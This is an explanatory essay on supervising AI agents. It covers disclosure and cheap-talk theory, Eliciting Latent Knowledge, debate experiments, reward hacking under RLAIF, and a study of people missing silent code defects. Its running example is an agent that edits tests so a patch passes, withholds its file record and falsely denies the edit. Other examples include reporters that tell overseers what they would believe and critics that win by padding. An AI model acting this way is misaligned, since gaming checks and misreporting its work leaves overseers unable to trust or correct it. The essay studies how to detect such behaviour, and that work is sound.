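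However, the supervisor has to know that the agent has the record. The economist Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that if some people have no evidence to show, others can withhold theirs and pass as people who have none. Suppose the record is unavailable for 20% of patches. A passing patch without a record is then correct only 55% of the time, so the supervisor rejects it and loses a fifth of the good patches in A. If the record is missing for more than two thirds of patches, the supervisor does better to approve passing patches without one, and the agent can again get B approved by leaving the record out.

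Claims that nobody can check are much weaker. Economists call them *cheap talk*, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much information they can convey. Suppose a job is equally likely to need any amount of time from 0 to 10 hours, and the agent knows how much. The supervisor wants to grant exactly that much time, but the agent always wants an hour more. Each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between the time granted and the time they want. If the supervisor believed exact figures, the agent would add an hour to every one.

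A vaguer answer can be credible. Suppose the agent calls a job "short" if it needs less than 3 hours and "long" otherwise, and the supervisor grants the average for each, 1.5 hours for a short job and 6.5 for a long one. An agent with a 3-hour job wants 4 hours, and both grants are 2.5 hours away from that. If the job is shorter, the agent prefers 1.5 hours, and if it is longer, 6.5, so it has no reason to lie. The agent's answer works like a view with two cells. There could be many more cells if the agent wanted only a few minutes extra, but if it wanted 2.5 hours extra or more, nothing it said would be credible.

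An agent that wants approval regardless of what it has done will say "I did not edit the tests" in both A and B, so hearing this leaves the odds between them at six to one. An agent's unchecked statements can be more informative when it shares the supervisor's goals, as with the warehouse robot's request for a review.

### Asking a model what it knows

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center asked how to train an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, the camera would show nothing wrong. But if the system is good at predicting the results of its actions, it may well have an internal representation of where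 the diamond went.

Asking questions is attractive because each new sensor covers only the tricks its designers thought of, while a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still there?" would cover every trick. It could even alert a supervisor to a situation like B that they had never imagined.

Suppose developers train a "reporter", a component that answers questions using the system's internal state, and reward it for right answers to questions people can check. Two different reporters would do equally well in training. One gives the answer that the system's internal state supports, and the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that answer. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, and then nobody knows which answer to reward. If the graders sometimes make mistakes, the second reporter may score higher, because it predicts the mistakes.

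In the patch example, a supervisor who grades the answer to "Did you edit the tests?" by looking at the test report will reward "no" in both A and B. Full audits of a random sample would catch a reporter that answered "no" in both, but not one that gives the answer an engineer would believe after opening the test file. That reporter would answer correctly about B but mislead the supervisor about anything the engineer would miss, such as a special case hidden deep in the program. Better audits therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several other ways to favour the honest reporter, such as penalising reporters that use more computation, and described how each could fail.

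### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

A supervisor can also set two informed parties against each other. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other before a human judge, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If the debaters can prove what they say, disclosure theory gives some reason to expect debate to work, because each side benefits from revealing facts that hurt the other.

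The early experiments that supported debate gave the judge less information than the debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers, and could reveal short quotations that the judge knew were genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar experiment with language models as debaters and a program that verified their quotations. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

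| Study | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Single adviser | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

In the first study, the judges' initial beliefs were almost always close to 50%, so they had little idea of the answer without help. Judges did better with human debates than with human advisers, even though the debates revealed less of the story on average (3.5% compared with 5.8%). In about half of the mistakes with a human adviser, the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of them, evidence that an opponent can supply in a debate.

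Khan and colleagues tested what the quotations contributed. Model judges did worse when debaters could only argue, because it was easier to lie. The judges did best when debaters could only quote, better than with quotations and arguments together, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Letting human judges ask the debaters questions did not change their accuracy. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the real one couldn't tell.

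In the patch example, a critic who can quote the agent's file record can show that the agent edited the tests in B, but has no such edit to show in A. Suppose the critic misses three edits in ten. A supervisor who approves every passing patch unless the critic proves an edit then earns 0.48 per patch, up from 0.20. If the critic could only assert the edit, a critic who wanted to win would assert it in A too, and the supervisor would learn nothing.

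*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of task directly. In only three of its nine sets of questions, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On those three, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than without help, but judges did better still when they read the article themselves. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and science, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. The large gains in these studies therefore came mostly from giving the judge new information.

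Debate seems to have helped less on the logic questions because the judge itself made logical errors. The strongest judge did so in 11 of 12 failures that Kenton and colleagues examined, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

### A fairer comparison

The two usual comparisons make debate look better than it is because both baselines are easy to beat. One is a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the other is a judge who has less information and no help. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) also object to measuring the judge's accuracy, because a judge who simply believed whatever a mostly truthful model chose to argue would be right most of the time without any oversight.

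Instead, they measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. Let *p*₁ be the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model argues for it, and *p*₂ the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model argues for the false one. The *agent score difference* is log *p*₁ − log *p*₂. If a judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything, the difference is 0, and the model has no incentive to argue for the truth rather than a falsehood.

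In a trial with 100 primary-school mathematics problems, where some models had a calculator and the judge did not, debate scored highest. The judge scored lower when it could question a single adviser than when it worked alone, apparently because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead. The trial used one small judge model, and the models lied because the researchers told them to, so a model with its own reasons to deceive might do so more effectively.

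### Debate when nothing is hidden

More recent studies have tested debate without hiding a text from the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after hearing a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing from a single adviser.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a larger improvement on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while a single adviser again did not improve it. A weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Many final answers were still wrong. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken view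 of the topic, so the starting figures do not measure how much people usually know.

Neither study hid a text from the judges, but the debaters probably knew many facts that the judges did not. Some of the improvement could therefore come from new information, and neither result shows how much.

Carro and colleagues got mixed results when models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. Groups of up to seven model judges did not do significantly better after a debate. In groups of copies of one model, minorities gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more varied groups, which fits the idea that an extra observer helps only if it sees something the others miss.

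*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that debate can improve a judge's reasoning. The judges saw the whole problem, which was a programming task or a logic puzzle, and the proposed solution. A critic from a stronger model then argued that the solution was right or wrong. Judges did better with the critic than when they heard only from the model that wrote the solution, but only in three of five pairings of models. In those three, they improved by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. Most of the gain came from approving fewer wrong solutions.

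A good critic might point to an input that makes the program fail. Such an input can be hard to find but is easy to check, and the judge could in principle have found it alone. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked less once it had the critic's opinion to rely on. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

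Debate may matter more during training, when a model has time to learn a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards from a weaker model that judged its solutions. Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The judge stayed accurate for much longer when they added a critic that received a higher reward if the judge rejected the solution. The trained model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, while a model trained on the known answers reached 77.3%.

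Without a word limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit stopped this but left the critic less room to explain real errors.

A debate that leads to the right verdict can still affect the judge in other ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that rules can make each statement accurate without controlling what else the transcript conveys. A debater might choose true statements that also change the judge's mind about a different question. Carro and colleagues tested judges before and after a debate on questions related to the one debated. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, but the difference was not statistically significant.

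### Evidence people could have produced

Sometimes the supervisor can get the missing evidence without anyone's help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to do six short Python tasks. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on any input and question the agent, so nothing about the defect was hidden from them. The table shows how far they got in the 71 tasks that had such a defect and gave usable results.

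| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other means, for a total of 28. In 34 tasks, they neither produced the decisive evidence nor fixed the defect. Many had rerun the example they were given, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown the mistake, because the balance should have been zero. Testing a cancelled charge was also sensible but would not have shown it.

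The automatic checks gave the same view of correct and defective programs, but participants could tell them apart by choosing the right input. Choosing the right question therefore mattered as much as being willing to ask one. Success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate reflects these particular defects more than how often people miss defects in general.

Participants rarely noticed that their checks had been too weak. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the final program at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure may have made them more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop is weak evidence at best.

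Halfway through, participants saw how their first three programs had done. They ran extra checks about as often after this feedback (in 32 of 35 tasks) as before it (33 of 36). But more of the later checks exposed the defect, and participants understood the results better. They fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second half, up from 10 of 36 in the first.
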